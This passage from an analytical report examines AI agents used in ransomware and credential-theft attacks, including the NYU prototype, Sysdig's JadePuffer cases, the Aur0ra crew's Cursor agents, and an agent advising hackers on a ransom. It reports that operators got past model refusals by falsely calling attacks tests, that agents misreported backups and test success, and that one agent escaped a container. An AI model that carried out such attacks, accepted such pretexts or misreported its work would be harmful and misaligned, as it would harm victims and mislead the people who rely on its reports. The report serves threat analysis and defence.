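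Google saw a similar shift. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. The agents ran the scans and fixed errors without help, and the attacker got thousands of other organisations' credentials. Google also caught a China-linked espionage group using its Gemini model to design an automated attack framework, but the group got no further than trying to build it.

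Google Threat Intelligence Group nevertheless wrote in that report, on 8 September 2026, that it had not yet observed attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. Diario TI's *Google detecta agentes de IA capaces de automatizar el robo masivo* read this more narrowly, as meaning that no such system had found and exploited zero-days against real targets. The retailer campaign's wave of attacks began two days after Google's report. It was close to fully autonomous, but the operator still launched attacks and gave orders.

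By November Google had found a system that went further, exploit_agent, on an exposed server. It compares versions of popular web applications from before and after a fix to look for the flaw, then writes an exploit and launches it. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* quotes the Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee as saying this was the first attacker Google had identified who automated all of these steps to gain unauthorised access to organisations.

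The server also held data stolen from victims. But exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have a fix, and a note in one of its files describes it as a pilot, so the November finding doesn't show that criminals can automate zero-day attacks. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google thinks models do especially well with such flaws because the models have less material to search.

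The tools are spreading too. Google found Cairn, the agent used in the retailer campaign, in intrusions against American aerospace targets. On 13 November the FBI warned that ARTEX, a similar open-source framework, lets people with minimal technical skill attack many organisations at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

Google finds that such frameworks currently sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This matters less to an extortionist, who only has to stay hidden until the data is stolen, than to a spy who wants to stay for months.

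### What was missing for coercion

To coerce their victims, GTG-1002's operators would have needed to tell them about the theft. That would have ended the spying, because the victims would have changed their passwords and removed the intruders' access. The operators would also have needed a demand the victims could meet and a way to assure them that complying would end the matter, which a state that denies any involvement can hardly do.

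Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the group had used Claude because it wanted to be seen, to show Washington what Beijing's hackers can do. This is speculation, and the group may simply have preferred the better model. Even if she is right, the display would not be coercion in Schelling's sense unless Washington also knew what Beijing wanted it to do and what would happen if it refused.

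The retailers' attacker was closer to having what extortion requires. A company that has lost several hundred thousand card records faces fines and angry customers, and would pay something to keep the theft quiet. To demand a ransom, the attacker would have had to send the company a sample of the stolen data, the sum demanded and a deadline. GTG-2002 had used Claude to set ransom amounts and write ransom notes a year earlier, so this step required no new AI capability.

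The operator would also have had to stop using the cards. By the earlier inequality, a retailer should pay less than (p − q) × L, where p is the chance that the theft comes out if the retailer refuses, q is the chance if it pays, and L is its loss if the theft comes out. Suppose L is $3 million and p is 0.9. If the operator is already selling the cards, banks will probably trace the fraud back to the retailer whether or not it pays. If q is therefore 0.8, the retailer should pay less than $300,000. If the operator had kept the cards unused and q were 0.2, the limit would be $2.1 million.

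Unlike skimming, extortion requires negotiating with victims, so it would also have taken more of the operator's time unless agents handled the negotiations as well. With 27 companies attacked in six days, the operator could have faced 27 negotiations in the same week, each with its own lawyers and requests for proof.

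## Ransomware run by a model: the New York University prototype and JadePuffer

In August 2025, about a year before the attacks on the retailers, researchers at New York University (NYU) built ransomware in which a language model chooses files, attacks them and writes the ransom note. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported that an AI agent had carried out a similar attack on a real database, from the break-in to the ransom demand.

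### How the prototype works

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that carries instructions in plain English instead of the prewritten malicious code found in ordinary ransomware. The program sends these instructions to a language model over the network, runs the code it receives and returns the results to the model. The code therefore differs from one run to the next, even on the same machine.

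The researchers' threat model assumes that the attacker has already put the program on the victim's machine, where it runs with an ordinary user's rights, and that the machine can reach a language model. The attacker starts the program and then gives up control. The prototype doesn't try to gain higher privileges, spread to other machines or evade security software, and Raz and colleagues left out negotiation and payment. At the payroll company, it would take over on a machine the attackers had already reached and stop after writing the demand.

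In between, it goes through four phases:

1. Reconnaissance. The model writes code that identifies the machine and lists the user's files.
2. Leverage. The model picks out the files that look sensitive and writes code to read them.
3. Launch. The model decides whether to copy the files out, encrypt them or destroy them, and writes the code to do it.
4. Notification. The model writes a ransom note based on what it has learned about the victim.

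After running code, the program sends the output to the model to judge whether the code worked. If it didn't, the program uses the model's comments in the next attempt. This resembles an agent's loop, but the NYU team fixed the order of the phases in advance, and each request covers a single task, so the model never receives the whole plan. On Lazer and colleagues' scale, the prototype falls somewhere between level 2 (tools in a preset order) and level 3 (a system that picks its own route).

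### Three machines and two models

Raz and colleagues tested the prototype on a Windows PC, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. They did ten runs on each machine. For each run, they planted ten sensitive files, such as tax returns or access keys, among harmless ones, for a total of 200 to 500 files.

They compared two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. They avoided commercial services, whose providers block such requests and suspend accounts. The table gives the share of runs in which each task succeeded, or a range where the share varied between machines.

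| Phase | Task | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Identify the machine | 100% | 90–100% |
| Reconnaissance | List the files | 100% | 100% |
| Leverage | Pick out sensitive files | 90–100% | 70% |
| Leverage | Read them | 10–40% | 90–100% |
| Launch | Choose an action | 100% | 100% |
| Launch | Copy files from the personal computer | 70% | 50% |
| Launch | Encrypt files on the server | 90% | 80% |
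| Launch | Destroy files on the controller | 100% | 90% |
| Notification | Write the ransom note | 100% | 100% |

The success rates for picking out sensitive files overstate how well the models did. Raz and colleagues write that this phase succeeds only if the model finds all ten planted files. Yet they report that the larger model found on average 83 per cent of the sensitive files on the personal computer, 78 per cent on the server and 48 per cent on the controller, while the smaller model found 78, 72 and 38 per cent. A model that misses about half of the controller's files can't have found all ten in every run, so Raz and colleagues must have used a looser standard to calculate the success rates. They suggest that the controller was harder because its critical files are often configuration files, which aren't private and whose importance may only be clear from their contents.

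The models also had an easy version of the task, because they chose from a list of file names and many of the names described the contents, such as a family's social security numbers. The payroll directors' email thread would be in a mailbox file whose name gave no hint of it.

The larger model was better at finding sensitive files but usually refused to read them. In a run on the company server that Raz and colleagues examined closely, it refused to write code that would display private data, but then encrypted all nine files it had picked. The refusal reduced the attacker's leverage somewhat but didn't protect the victim from encryption. The ransom note from that run lacked personal details because the model had not seen the files' contents. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that both models consistently produced personalised notes, since most of the larger model's notes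 can't have used much more than file names and facts about the machine. Raz and colleagues also argue that personalised notes make victims more likely to comply, but the experiment can't show this because no victim received one.

Both models chose the action the researchers considered right for each machine: copying on the personal computer, encryption on the server and destruction on the controller. In one run on the server, the smaller model also chose copying. Destroying a controller's files, however, is sabotage and works poorly as extortion.

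An attacker can restore files in return for a ransom only if the encryption is reversible. The larger model always implemented the prescribed cipher correctly, but the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its encryption code otherwise worked. Most of its errors were small enough for an attacker to write a matching decryption program, but Raz and colleagues warn that in rare cases such an error could make the files unrecoverable.

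A complete run of the NYU prototype covers only the last part of an attack, on a single machine. It used about 23,000 tokens, which the NYU team priced at $0.70 with GPT-5, or only the cost of hardware with an open model. By comparison, no model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

Raz and colleagues also looked for traces that a defender might notice. In a monitored sandbox, the prototype showed none of the bursts of disk and processor activity typical of ordinary ransomware, which they attribute to the small number of files it attacked. However, the recording also missed expected signs of the files being overwritten, so a gap in the monitoring may partly explain the result. They recommend that defenders plant decoy files, monitor access to sensitive files and control which programs may contact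 a language model.

### The false alarm over PromptLock

In late August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. This was the NYU prototype, as Tom's Hardware's *AI powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reported. The NYU team had uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, while testing the prototype.

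Analysts who study a sample can work out what a program is built to do, but not necessarily who built it or whether anyone has used it against a victim. Once PromptLock turned out to be the New York University prototype, there was no known case of a criminal letting a model run a ransomware attack. Tom's Hardware considered the economics of such attacks still conjecture.

### JadePuffer's attack on a production database

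Ten months later, Sysdig found what it believes is the first such case, and it calls the attacker JadePuffer. Michael Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, described the late June 2026 attack in *JADEPUFFER* on 1 July.

The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. A flaw in older versions lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without a password. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in April 2025, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA soon added it to its list of flaws that attackers were already using, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*. The server was still running a vulnerable version more than a year later.

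Once inside, the agent searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to cloud and AI services. It copied Langflow's own database and scanned the internal network. It also took a file of credentials from a file store that still had its default password, and set the server to contact the attacker's machine every half hour.

The main target was a different server, which held a production database and a service called Nacos. Nacos stores the addresses and settings that the many small programs in a large application use to find each other and run. The agent logged in to the database with its most powerful account and created an administrator account for itself in Nacos. It spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the rest of the machine, apparently without success. Then it encrypted all 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a demand with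 a Bitcoin address and an email address. Finally, it deleted whole databases, using code that included comments on which ones were most worth destroying.

The demand inaccurately listed customer data and personal information as encrypted, along with the configuration items. The code Clark published encrypts only the configuration items, and the agent deleted customer databases instead of encrypting them. The agent also noted in its code that it had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. Claude made similar false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign, but that campaign had operators to check them.

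Several outside experts were more struck by the state of the victim's systems than by the agent. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, security consultant John Bambenek says the key detail is that the flaw was already known. Shane Barney of Keeper Security, which sells password management, called the attack a credential management failure at machine speed, The Decoder reports. Clark agrees that none of the techniques was new, but he thinks a model stringing them together was.

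### The signs that a model was acting

Sysdig had more than 600 commands that arrived at the Langflow server, but not the agent's instructions or its conversation with the operator. It had to infer from the commands who or what had written them. Clark offers four lines of evidence.

The first is that the code contained comments in ordinary English, which described the purpose of each step and ranked databases by how much the attacker stood to gain from them. Clark argues that people don't annotate commands they will use only once, whereas models do so by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't establish who decided to run it, because a person who copies commands out of a chatbot copies the comments too.

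Clark's second argument concerns speed. The agent created its administrator account in Nacos at 19:34:24 and failed to log in 12 seconds later. After another 12 seconds, it tried a different account and prepared a new password. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and created a new one by a different method. It logged in 11 seconds later.

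A person could hardly have read the result, worked out the cause and written the new code in that time. A conventional script can react faster, but only to failures its programmer foresaw, and the agent made similarly specific corrections elsewhere. When it couldn't delete one database because of a link to another, its next command dealt with the link. It is somewhat unclear how well the agent understood the failed login. Clark infers the cause from the code, and the agent changed the password as well as the method, so it may have been testing two explanations at once. The corrections are still the best evidence in the report that a model was reading results and choosing the next step, but they don't rule out a person who watched or pressed a key to approve each command.

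Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read a text planted on the target and did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. This could be the most convincing sign, because a conventional scanner would not be expected to react to a sentence in English. But nobody else can judge how convincing it is, because Clark reveals neither the text nor the reaction, presumably so that Sysdig can use the trick again.

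The mention of planted text also suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy set up to observe attackers, as does a passing reference to a captured file inside a "jail", or closed-off environment. Clark doesn't confirm this. If the server was a decoy, that would explain how Sysdig could record the attack in such detail, and the production database probably belonged to someone else.

The fourth item is the Bitcoin address in the ransom demand, which appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. A model might have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions and is now empty. The operator may control the wallet, or a stranger may be collecting money sent there by mistake. Clark says that Sysdig can't tell which, so the address is weak evidence that a model ran the attack.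 If a model did reproduce the address from its training data, a victim who paid would have sent the money to the wrong person.

Clark calls the four lines of evidence independent, but the comments and the corrections come from the same commands, and of the other two, one is unexplained and one can't be checked. Together, the four make it very likely that a model wrote the code and responded to errors. They are much weaker evidence of what the operator had told it to do. Anthropic could read the GTG-1002 operators' instructions, and Gambit recovered the prompts used by the retailers' attacker. Sysdig had no such record, so it isn't known whether the agent was told to encrypt the configuration items or did so without being told.

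It isn't known which model the agent ran on. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* states that Sysdig found evidence of several, and cites keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. According to Clark's report, however, the agent was searching the victim's server for those keys to steal them, so they aren't evidence of which models drove the attack.

### What the person did

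Clark's report describes a complete extortion operation "driven end-to-end" by a language model. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reported that there was "no human at the keyboard". Clark then told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation, pointed the agent at its target, and provided the servers that sent the agent its orders and were supposed to receive stolen data. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* adds that a person had also found the credentials used to break in.

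The two versions are compatible if "end-to-end" means from the first command on the Langflow server to the ransom demand, but not if it means that an AI also searched for someone to extort.

The credentials matter most. The agent logged in to the production database using the password for the database's most powerful account, but Sysdig never saw it find that password. Clark's report calls the password's origin unknown. CyberScoop says a person must have obtained it in an earlier break-in. That is a reasonable inference, but the agent could also have found it in a session that Sysdig didn't record.

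An attacker with that password could have encrypted the configuration items without exploiting Langflow, because the database accepted connections from the internet. The agent's searches on the first server show that it could explore a system and follow up what it found, but they don't seem to have contributed much to the damage. JadePuffer is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that an agent can find its way from one machine to the next, an ability that the AISI and Carnegie Mellon networks test directly.

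Clark nevertheless concludes that the skill needed to run ransomware has dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent. But nobody knows how skilled the operator was, so it is unclear how much uplift the agent provided. The Decoder points out that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting attacks of this kind.

The agent's quick corrections have also led to some exaggeration. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, told ITPro that defenders now have seconds, rather than hours, between the first warning and serious damage. The agent fixed a login in 31 seconds, but it spent eight minutes on one fruitless search. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos described such attacks to TechTarget as "noisy, but fast", because an agent tries things, fails and tries again.

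### A ransom for a key that nobody kept

The agent encrypted the configuration items with a random key. It displayed the key once, in the command's output, and did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying.

He may be slightly too certain. The agent reacted to errors from its other commands, so it evidently received their output, and the key might survive in its log. But there is no sign that the agent or its operator meant to keep the key, and it would not have restored the deleted databases.

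Ransomware normally gives an attacker good leverage because, as Jun argued, only the attacker can undo the damage, but once the key is gone, nobody can. The most a victim should pay is still (p − q) × L, where p is now the chance that the data stays lost if the victim refuses, and q is the chance that it stays lost if the victim pays. Suppose the loss L is $1 million and the victim has no backup, so p is 1. If the victim thinks there is a 10% chance that the attacker's key won't work, q is 0.1 and the limit is $900,000. If the victim knows that there is no key, q is also 1 and the limit is zero.

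JadePuffer's victim could not have known this from the demand. A lost key therefore doesn't stop the first victim from paying, but it does hurt other criminals once word gets around. Suppose that a third of all attacks come from agents that lose their keys, that the rest fail to restore the data one time in ten, and that victims can't tell them apart. Then

q = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4

and the limit falls from $900,000 to $600,000, even for attackers who look after their keys.

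Such attackers can prove that they have the key by decrypting a few items before payment, and victims can ask them to do so. This works less well for deleted databases, because the attacker has to produce some of the data it claims to have copied, and JadePuffer's agent may have had none.

It is unclear why the agent discarded the key. A model asked to write ransomware might produce code that looks right but gives the victim no way to recover the data. Or the operator may have wanted to destroy the data and used the ransom demand as cover. The threat-intelligence company ZeroFox considered the first kind of failure typical, judging that the code agents then produced was unreliable and likely to result in extortion demands that didn't work. It expected the next such campaign to come from an unknown or little-regarded group rather than one of the ten leading ransomware operators. This makes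 sense because an established group has a reputation to lose. ZeroFox had also not yet seen anyone sell a ready-made kit for agent-run attacks, but by November the FBI was warning about a free one.

This qualifies Clark's point about skill. Running an agent may now be enough to wreck a poorly protected database, but getting paid still required somebody to make sure the key existed, the payment address was right and the demand matched what had happened.

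### A second attack with better encryption

JadePuffer soon came back to the same Langflow server, and this time it had a key that payment could buy. Clark (2026) described the new attack in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July. (The server was still open to the same flaw after Sysdig had published a report about it, which is another hint that it was a decoy.)

The agent now tried to install a finished ransomware program, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE. The program encrypts files with a fresh key, then locks that key with a second one built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can unlock the first key, so if the operator has kept the private key, payment could in principle restore the files. The ransom note promises a decryption key within 48 hours of contact and threatens to delete it permanently after seven days of silence.

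Clark attributes both attacks to one operator mainly because ENCFORGE contains the same email address as the first ransom demand. The match also makes it less likely that a model invented the address on the spot, a possibility the first report left open.

The agent behaved much as before. When it failed to download the program, it wrote a series of scripts to escape Langflow's container and install the program on the underlying machine. Each script corrected a fault in the one before, and the agent reached the last in about five and a half minutes. Clark presents this as a working escape. But the last script copies the program from where the failed download should have put it, and he doesn't say how many files the program encrypted, if any.

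Raz and colleagues had the model in the NYU prototype write new encryption code for every victim. JadePuffer's operator also began with improvised code, but later gave the agent a fixed program, ENCFORGE, to deliver. Clark describes this change as an evolution of the attacker. Singer and colleagues had found with Incalmo that models did better when conventional programs carried out the tasks. An extortionist has even more reason to use a fixed program, because faulty encryption can lose them the ransom and they can test a finished program before using it. Defenders can also recognise a fixed program more easily once they have a copy, though no antivirus product flagged ENCFORGE when Sysdig examined it.

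The program looks for about 180 types of file, many of which hold trained AI models or the data used to train them. Clark estimates that rebuilding one model for business use would cost between $75,000 and $500,000. That is a fair guide to L only for a victim that has no recent copy, because a company can back up a trained model like any other file. Clark's own recommendations advise doing so, although he calls a trained model the one thing an organisation can't simply restore.

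ENCFORGE can't send data out of a network, and in the second attack Sysdig saw no theft and no website for publishing stolen files. The operator therefore had no threat beyond the encryption, so a victim with a good backup could ignore the demand.

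## Ransomware crews that work with AI agents: Aur0ra and 3AM

Ransomware crews usually have a website for publishing stolen files and a history of dealing with victims. JadePuffer's operator had an AI agent but no such website and no known history with victims. In 2026 one crew, Aur0ra, used AI agents to spread through its victims' networks, and an attacker working with another crew, 3AM, probably used them in a similar way against a group of British schools.

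### Who does what in a crew

Many ransomware crews work like franchises, an arrangement known as ransomware as a service. A core team writes the encryption program and runs a website where victims negotiate and a leak site where the crew publishes the files of victims who don't pay. Affiliates break into companies, steal data and start the encryption. The core team and the affiliates split the ransom. The security company Vali Cyber describes Aur0ra as this kind of operation.

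Much of the coercion happens through the leak site. According to the security company Darktrace, a group called World Leaks uses its site to press victims and build a reputation among other criminals, and it gives journalists access to stolen data 24 hours before everyone else. A new victim who sees many entries on a leak site learns that the crew carries out its threats, which raises p in the earlier inequality. The victim can learn almost nothing from the site about q, the chance of publication after payment, because victims who paid and got what they paid for don't appear on it.

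Crews can also disappear after a company has paid them for silence, leaving no group to keep the promise. RansomHub's servers went offline in April 2025, and within weeks DragonForce seemed to have taken over its people and infrastructure, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

Aur0ra's affiliates seem to keep the larger share of each ransom. The security company CloudSEK (2026) worked with TRM Labs, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, to trace payments to the crew and found four splits. The larger share ranged from 54 to 79 per cent, and The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) attributes it to the affiliates. CloudSEK's contacts also said that the two sides negotiate the split for each victim, based on factors including the size of the ransom and the victim's revenue. But money from both shares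 passed through some of the same wallets, so the shares may be less separate than the percentages suggest.

### Ten, seven or more than twenty victims

Aur0ra, also written Aurora, is a Russian-speaking group that appeared around April 2026. One of its affiliates left a server open to the internet. The server held the encryption program, attack tools, a command history and chats with Cursor, SpaceX's AI coding assistant. CloudSEK and Gambit, the company that later exposed the retailer campaign, both published reports on this material on 27 August. Reuters examined part of the chats itself, and its account appears in Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. The victim counts in the resulting headlines differ, mostly because they cover different things.

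| Number | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Ransomware.Live, a tracking site cited by The Hacker News | Publicly listed victims of the whole group by the end of August |
| More than 20, in nine countries | CloudSEK | Organisations that one affiliate compromised between April and July, with or without AI |
| 17 | CloudSEK | Those among the 20 or more where the affiliate got deep into the network |
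| 10 | Gambit | Organisations against which the operator used the Cursor agent |
| At least 7 | Reuters | Companies breached with the agent's help, six of which Reuters identified |
| 4 | CloudSEK | The affiliate's victims that later appeared on the leak site |

The ten victims Gambit reported are probably among the 20 or more CloudSEK reported, because the two companies apparently worked from the same exposed server. Neither company names the victims, so outsiders can't compare the lists. If all ten are on CloudSEK's list, the affiliate used the agent against at most about half of its known victims.

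Reuters's count of seven breaches is a minimum, and its difference from Gambit's count of ten doesn't mean that three attacks failed. The six companies Reuters identified include a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a Scottish agency that inspects helicopter landing sites. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports these six alongside Gambit's ten for the same period, and OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* treats seven as the number of confirmed breaches. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to each break-in, or whether every break-in led to theft and a demand.

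Even ten may be too low. Gambit's chats run from 8 April to 21 May, though *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) gives the end date as 26 May. But CloudSEK describes heavy use of Cursor in the final weeks of a record that continues into July. Either the two companies date the material differently or the operator kept using the agent after Gambit's chats end.

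### What the agents did after the break-in

In at least one Aur0ra attack, the attackers broke in by flooding employees with email, then phoning them, posing as the IT help desk, and offering to fix the problem, The Hacker News reports. In Gambit's ten cases, the operator gave the agent a working login or an existing route into the network. The agent then had to turn that access into control of the network, which is roughly the task AISI tests in The Last Ones.

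Coker reports that the agent set up connections to the victim's network, scanned for machines, worked out what a stolen account was allowed to do, and attacked weaknesses in the systems that handle logins. Some orders named a tool or referred to a plan the agent had written earlier, while others gave only an objective. The agent therefore moved between level 1 on Lazer and colleagues' scale of autonomy, where an agent follows explicit instructions, and level 3, where it chooses its own route.

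Most commands failed on the first attempt, and the agent or the operator then revised them, sometimes repeatedly. Some of the revised commands worked, but in other cases the operator got only a report on what the agent had tried. The agent's estimates of success were also unreliable. According to logs that Reuters read, it rated one recommended exploit's chance of success as very high, although most of its first attempts failed.

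The agent's failures are unsurprising given the model it ran on. Gambit found that it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cyber time horizon AISI had put at 16 minutes, and breaking through a company's network takes much longer than that. The operator could partly compensate by noticing when the agent reached a dead end and redirecting it.

The agents seem more independent in the account from Sophos, a security company that recovered further material in late August. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, Sophos found that agents mapped networks, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little input from the operators. In some victims' networks, they gained administrator rights over the entire domain, the set of accounts and computers that a company manages together. Three of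 those victims later appeared on the leak site. CloudSEK, by contrast, noticed unusually sustained back-and-forth between operator and agent in the sessions it recovered.

The two descriptions may fit different sessions. Sophos found that operators moved over time from using Anthropic's models almost exclusively to using several models, including ones from xAI, Moonshot and Cursor itself. It also looked at a wider range of activity than Gambit's ten cases. Even "little input" can include the most important decisions. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and use quieter methods. Another asked for the location of the backup servers, which a victim could use to avoid paying.

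Sophos concluded that human operators handled the break-in and the encryption themselves. Vali Cyber reports that in one network, an agent located the servers that run the company's virtual machines, but the operator launched the encryption program by hand. No source explains why, though operators may already have had working methods for both steps. Encryption also makes the attack visible, and a mistake at that point can lose the crew the ransom, so an affiliate has good reason not to leave it to an agent whose first attempts usually fail.

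The agent refused a handful of requests, but this did little to slow the crew down because the operator almost always got past refusals by insisting that the attack was a test. Gambit could also read some of the model's written reasoning, which treated this false claim as proof that the work was legal.

### How much time the crew saved

Eyal Sela of Gambit told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster". This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much an agent helps a working ransomware crew, but it is an expert's guess, because Sela had logs of one operator working with an agent and no record of the same operator doing the same jobs without one.

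The phrase is also ambiguous. If the agent cut the time for a task by 30 to 50 per cent, a ten-hour job would take five to seven hours. If it raised the operator's pace by 30 to 50 per cent, the same job would take between 6 hours 40 minutes and 7 hours 42 minutes. The saving applies only to the tasks the agent helped with. It did not help with the break-in or the encryption, and nobody has reported that it helped with the negotiation.

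By CloudSEK's dates, the fastest case took barely two weeks from the affiliate's recorded access to the victim's appearance on the leak site. If three of those 14 days went on work the agent could help with, halving that time would have shortened the attack by only a day and a half, or about 11 per cent.

The time saved might be more noticeable to the affiliate. If hands-on work in networks limits the number of victims, cutting the time per victim by 30 per cent allows about 43 per cent more victims, and halving it allows twice as many. Whether the affiliate's earnings would also double depends on whether someone has time to negotiate with every victim.

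The crew's developers may have gained more from AI than the affiliate did. Sophos is highly confident that the group behind Aur0ra used AI to test whether its tools could evade security software and then passed similar technology to its associates. Sophos (2026) describes what appears to be the same project. About a dozen agents wrote malware and tested it against security products on separate virtual machines, which reduced weeks of manual trial and error to days. The operator later used the results in attacks involving ransomware and data theft.

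Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* notes that people directed and reviewed the agents' work. It also says the agents eventually reported that nearly all of their methods succeeded, although the recorded test results did not necessarily support this. A crew that trusted such reports could discover during an attack that its tools didn't work. Cutting development time from weeks to days is a large saving, but the time saved in producing a working tool may be smaller.

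Confirmed cases of criminals using AI still seem to be few. In a year of incident work up to June 2026, Sophos marked 86 cases as involving AI, reviewed each one, and confirmed fewer than half of them (34) as hostile AI activity. The 34 may include attackers who only posed as an AI company, since one of four further cases Sophos added was a fake Claude website that delivered malware. Missed cases are harder to count because an affiliate who leaves no chat logs can use an agent without anyone suspecting it.

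### The pauses between 3AM's commands

The Romanian security company Bitdefender inferred that the attackers of the British schools used a model, largely from the intervals between commands. It had only traces from the victims' machines, and nobody recovered a chat log.

3AM is another ransomware-as-a-service operation, first observed in February 2023. One of its affiliates got into a group of schools with connected networks by a route that Bitdefender could not determine. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) sets out the sequence:

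- 10 September 2026: the attacker took stored passwords from the backup system.
- 12 and 13 September: the attacker used a stolen administrator account to test connections to other machines.
- 14 September: the attacker created two hidden administrator accounts. The attacker then copied 40 files, mostly about finances, and sent them out of the network.
- 19 September: within about three hours, the attacker linked three separate domains so that accounts from one would work in the others. This opened the way to 50 machines, and the attacker encrypted 37 of them.

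*3AM Hits European Schools*, by Marius Baciu for Bitdefender, explains the timing argument. On 13 September the attacker sent a command, repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds, altered one detail 49 seconds later, and rewrote it for a different Windows tool 47 seconds after that. Across nine retries, the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds, regardless of how much the command had changed. Before this sequence, simpler commands had arrived two to 16 minutes apart.

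A person should take longer to make a larger change. Someone who types 200 characters a minute can alter a word in a few seconds but needs a minute and a half to type a new 300-character command, not counting the time to think of it. A model writes either in a few seconds. Baciu therefore thinks a person read the results and chose each new task, which took minutes, and a model handled the retries.

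He also cites the attacker's attempts to contact the backup software through the wrong port and with a login method that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation. Models make this kind of mistake when they write from memory. His other evidence is numbered versions of the same script and output that included its own labels. All of this is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also number their scripts and copy faulty examples from the internet.

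Several arrangements could produce the same pauses:

- A person could have pasted commands back and forth between a chatbot and the victim's network. Baciu raises this possibility himself. A model would still have written the commands, but a person would have seen each one before it ran.
- An experienced intruder could have kept several versions of a routine command in a file. Pasting a completely different version takes no longer than pasting one with a single change, so no model need have been involved.
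- The connection could have been slow. If each result took half a minute to come back, that delay would hide much of the difference between a small edit and a large one.

Nine retries are too few to rule these out. The delays are also weak evidence of an automated loop. JadePuffer's agent diagnosed a failed login and sent a correction in 31 seconds, and a loop has no obvious reason to wait 40 seconds before repeating a command unchanged. The pauses fit a person using a chatbot about as well as they fit an agent. Together, the pauses, errors and script style make it likely that a model wrote some of the commands, but they can't show how much the model did on its own.

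Baciu is careful about this. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's own machine, so it doesn't know which model was involved, where it ran or whether a person relayed its output. He also labels as interpretation his view that linking the domains was work that suited a model, because it consists of fiddly settings where each error message hints at the next attempt. (New links between domains are rare, he adds, and a defender can cheaply set an alarm for them.)

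Bitdefender's findings suggest that the affiliate gained convenience more than ability. The attack used familiar methods and mostly tools that come with Windows, and Bitdefender judged that it required no skill or money the attackers didn't already have. The company still expects such hybrid attacks to become more common in 2027 because they make economic sense for criminals.

### An agent that advised on the price

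In a case that Israel's Channel 12 revealed on 16 November 2026, an AI agent advised Russian hackers on a ransom demand and the bargaining over it. According to Israel National News' summary of the report, *Using AI agent* (2026), the hackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company, including financial reports, bank details and senior executives' personal information. They asked the agent how much the company could pay. It settled on about $500,000 and helped them plan the extortion and draft the demand. The 3AM evidence does not connect a model to the ransom demand.

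The company's representative replied that his manager would never approve such a sum, that experts put the usual cost of an attack like this at $60,000 to $80,000, and that he was willing to talk. The hackers gave this reply to the agent, which concluded that the company was open to negotiation and advised them to present the payment as insurance against a leak rather than as a penalty.

GTG-2002 had already used Claude to set ransom amounts. What was new here was that an agent interpreted a victim's answer and suggested the next move. The agent's first conclusion was easy to reach, since the representative had said outright that he would negotiate. It was harder to tell whether $60,000 to $80,000 was the company's real limit or an opening bid, and Israel National News doesn't mention any estimate from the agent.

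Describing the payment as insurance didn't change the terms of the deal. An insurer pays if the harm occurs, but the hackers would have caused the harm themselves and owed the company nothing if the files came out anyway. The value of their offer still depended on the difference between p and q, and the advice gave the company no new reason to believe q was low. It may have made the payment easier for the representative to explain to his manager, which has some value in a negotiation.

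The people involved seem to have sent the messages and made the final decisions themselves, with the agent as an adviser. NEWSru, a Russian-language Israeli news site, reported in its 21 November headline that a single hacker had AI both break into the network and negotiate. The two outlets disagree about whether one person or several did this, and about how much they delegated to AI.

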